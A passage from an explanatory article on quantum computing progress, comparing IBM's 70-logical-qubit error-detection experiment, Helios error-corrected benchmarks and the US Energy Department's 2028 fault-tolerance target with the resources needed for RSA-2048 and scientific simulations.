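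Speed is less of a problem. Finishing the RSA-2048 calculation in five days requires about 5,700 QUOPS per second, which Google's and IBM's processors already exceed without error correction. Error correction would slow them by an amount that depends on the code used.

Since 2018, scores have doubled about every 1.4 years for Quantinuum and every 2.1 years for IBM. At those rates, machines would reach the scores needed for RSA-2048 and FeMoco between 2050 and 2070. Some companies promise such machines for the early 2030s, which would require about four times the past rate of improvement. That may be possible, because the past trend describes machines without error correction, and a machine with an error rate below the error-correction threshold can improve much faster as it grows.

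### IBM's 70 logical qubits

IBM has reported many more operations than the 40 on Helios, but for a different kind of experiment. On 30 July, IBM (2026) announced that it and the University of Chicago had run a circuit with 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates. In November, IBM (2026) gave the number of hard operations, such as T gates, as 438.

Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*. The circuit in the current version of their paper has 64 logical qubits and 314 T gates. It replaced the original circuit because other researchers simulated that one with about 159 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 graphics chips. The new circuit joins the ends of the original line of qubits to form a ring, which makes it harder to simulate.

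The 64 logical qubits need only 76 physical ones because the machine detects errors without correcting them. The 12 extra qubits measure checks that catch 93% of single errors, and the team discards every run in which a check fails, which leaves about four runs in 10,000. In 14.5 minutes, the machine produced 1,389 usable samples. In these samples, two-qubit gates have an effective error rate of about 0.02%, a tenth of the rate on the bare hardware.

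Martiel and colleagues say that error detection can't scale indefinitely. If doubling the circuit's length squared that fraction, about one run in seven million would be kept, and at its present speed the machine would need roughly half an hour to produce one usable sample.

The T gates are also much easier here than in an error-corrected machine. The control software performs each one by shifting the phase it uses as a reference for a physical qubit, which adds no noise. The team placed T gates only where they don't disturb the checks. The 438 operations need no magic states, so they are easy for IBM's processor, though hard for an ordinary computer to simulate. The experiment is good evidence that quantum hardware can outperform known simulation methods, but weak evidence of how many T gates an error-corrected machine could perform today.

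### The 2028 target

The US Department of Energy wants companies to demonstrate fault-tolerant machines in 2028 with logical qubits "numbering in the low hundreds", and its Q Competition sets the minimum at 100. MeriTalk's *DOE Opens $215M Quantum Genesis Competition for Fault-Tolerant Systems* lists up to $1.5 million per company for early milestones, $100 million to share among teams that reach 100 logical qubits, and two more pools of $50 million each, one for reaching 150 and one for reaching 200. Only $2.5 million of this comes from the 2026 budget, and the rest depends on Congress.

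Sources differ by a factor of more than a thousand on the number of operations. The *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing*, written by the department's national laboratories, informed the competition and calls for 10,000 to 100,000 hard operations on at least 100 logical qubits. IBM uses the upper figure. FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race* reports "hundreds of millions of fault-tolerant operations".

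Both counts could be right. Designers sometimes count one operation for every logical qubit in every cycle of the machine, including idle qubits. If 100,000 hard operations run one after another and each takes ten cycles, a machine with 100 logical qubits performs 100 million operations by this count. FedScoop's *Oak Ridge teams up with IBM, AMD to launch quantum error correction* wrongly mixes the two counts when it describes hundreds of millions of operations as a 230-fold increase. IBM's 230-fold increase is from 438 hard operations to 100,000.

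Even that comparison understates the gap, because IBM's experiment only detects errors, while the target is for fault-tolerant machines. The error-corrected circuits on Helios used at most 20 T gates each.

In the conversion for RSA-2048, 2.8 billion T gates correspond to a QUOPS score of 250 million, or about 11 T gates per point. At that ratio, the target of 100,000 T gates would give a score of roughly 9,000. The true score would probably be higher, since shorter programs can use less precise rotations, which take fewer T gates. A machine that met the target would therefore be near the point where error correction should overtake the best uncorrected hardware.

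| | Logical qubits | Hard operations |
|---|---|---|
| Error-corrected QUOPS test on Helios | 4 | At most 20 |
| IBM's error-detection experiment, as announced in November | 70 | 438 |
| Energy Department's goal for 2028 | At least 100 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Electron model, 16 by 16 grid | 514 | 7.4 million |
| RSA-2048, one run | About 1,400 | 700 million |
| Production-scale machine in the Blueprint | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 10 billion |
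| Gluon simulation by Fermilab researchers | 33,000 | 23 billion |

The counts mix T and Toffoli gates, so only their orders of magnitude can be compared. The Fermilab researchers' gluon simulation would need at least 230,000 times as many hard operations as the 2028 machine is meant to perform.

### What faster design can change

Design work can improve a machine without changing its hardware. Proctor and colleagues ran the error-corrected test on Helios with three successive designs. Cleaner magic states and a change in how they randomised the runs raised the score from 24 to 40. In the third version, better use of error correction and more parallel operations raised the speed from 1.3 to 4.9 QUOPS per second.

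Choosing a better code can save many more physical qubits. At 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, a machine with 100 logical qubits needs 100,000 physical ones, about 640 times as many as IBM's 156-qubit processor has. At 150 per logical qubit, it needs 15,000, about 96 times as many. A team with software that compares codes quickly is more likely to find such a saving, provided the hardware can make the connections the code needs.

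Algorithms can get smaller as well. According to the Blueprint, current analyses suggest that a quantum computer might need more than 1,000 logical qubits and billions of hard operations to outperform the best supercomputers on scientific problems. The Blueprint estimates that focused research could reduce this to about 100 logical qubits and hundreds of thousands of hard operations. That would bring the first useful calculations close to the 2028 target.

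They are more cautious about the most studied problems, whose requirements may be hard to cut by more than a factor of 10 to 100. The score needed for RSA-2048 is about 166,000 times higher than today's best. If better algorithms supplied a factor of 100, most of the remaining factor of about 1,700 would have to come from better codes and hardware.

Between the release of CUDA-Q Logical and the end of 2028, a team could complete about 40 design studies if each took three weeks, or five if each took five months. Extra studies are most useful while the hardware can still change. Once a company has settled on a chip, a new design may have to wait for the next one, and faster design doesn't speed up making and testing chips.

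Software also can't make qubits less noisy or bring a chip's error rate below a code's threshold. A large machine needs fast classical electronics for decoding, control and calibration, and the Blueprint estimates the requirement at up to 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion calculations per second. A design can include all this equipment, but somebody still has to build it and get it to work together.

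Quick recompilation does help when hardware falls short of its specification. A team that planned for an error rate of 0.1% and measured 0.2% could enter the new value and see which parts of the design no longer work. Teams could also use small machines to test the compiler. They could compile the QUOPS circuits for the Steane code on Helios, add the machine's measured error rates, and predict the score before running the circuits. McCaskey and colleagues haven't reported this kind of comparison between predicted and measured scores, and the published result of 40 is a small enough case to start with.
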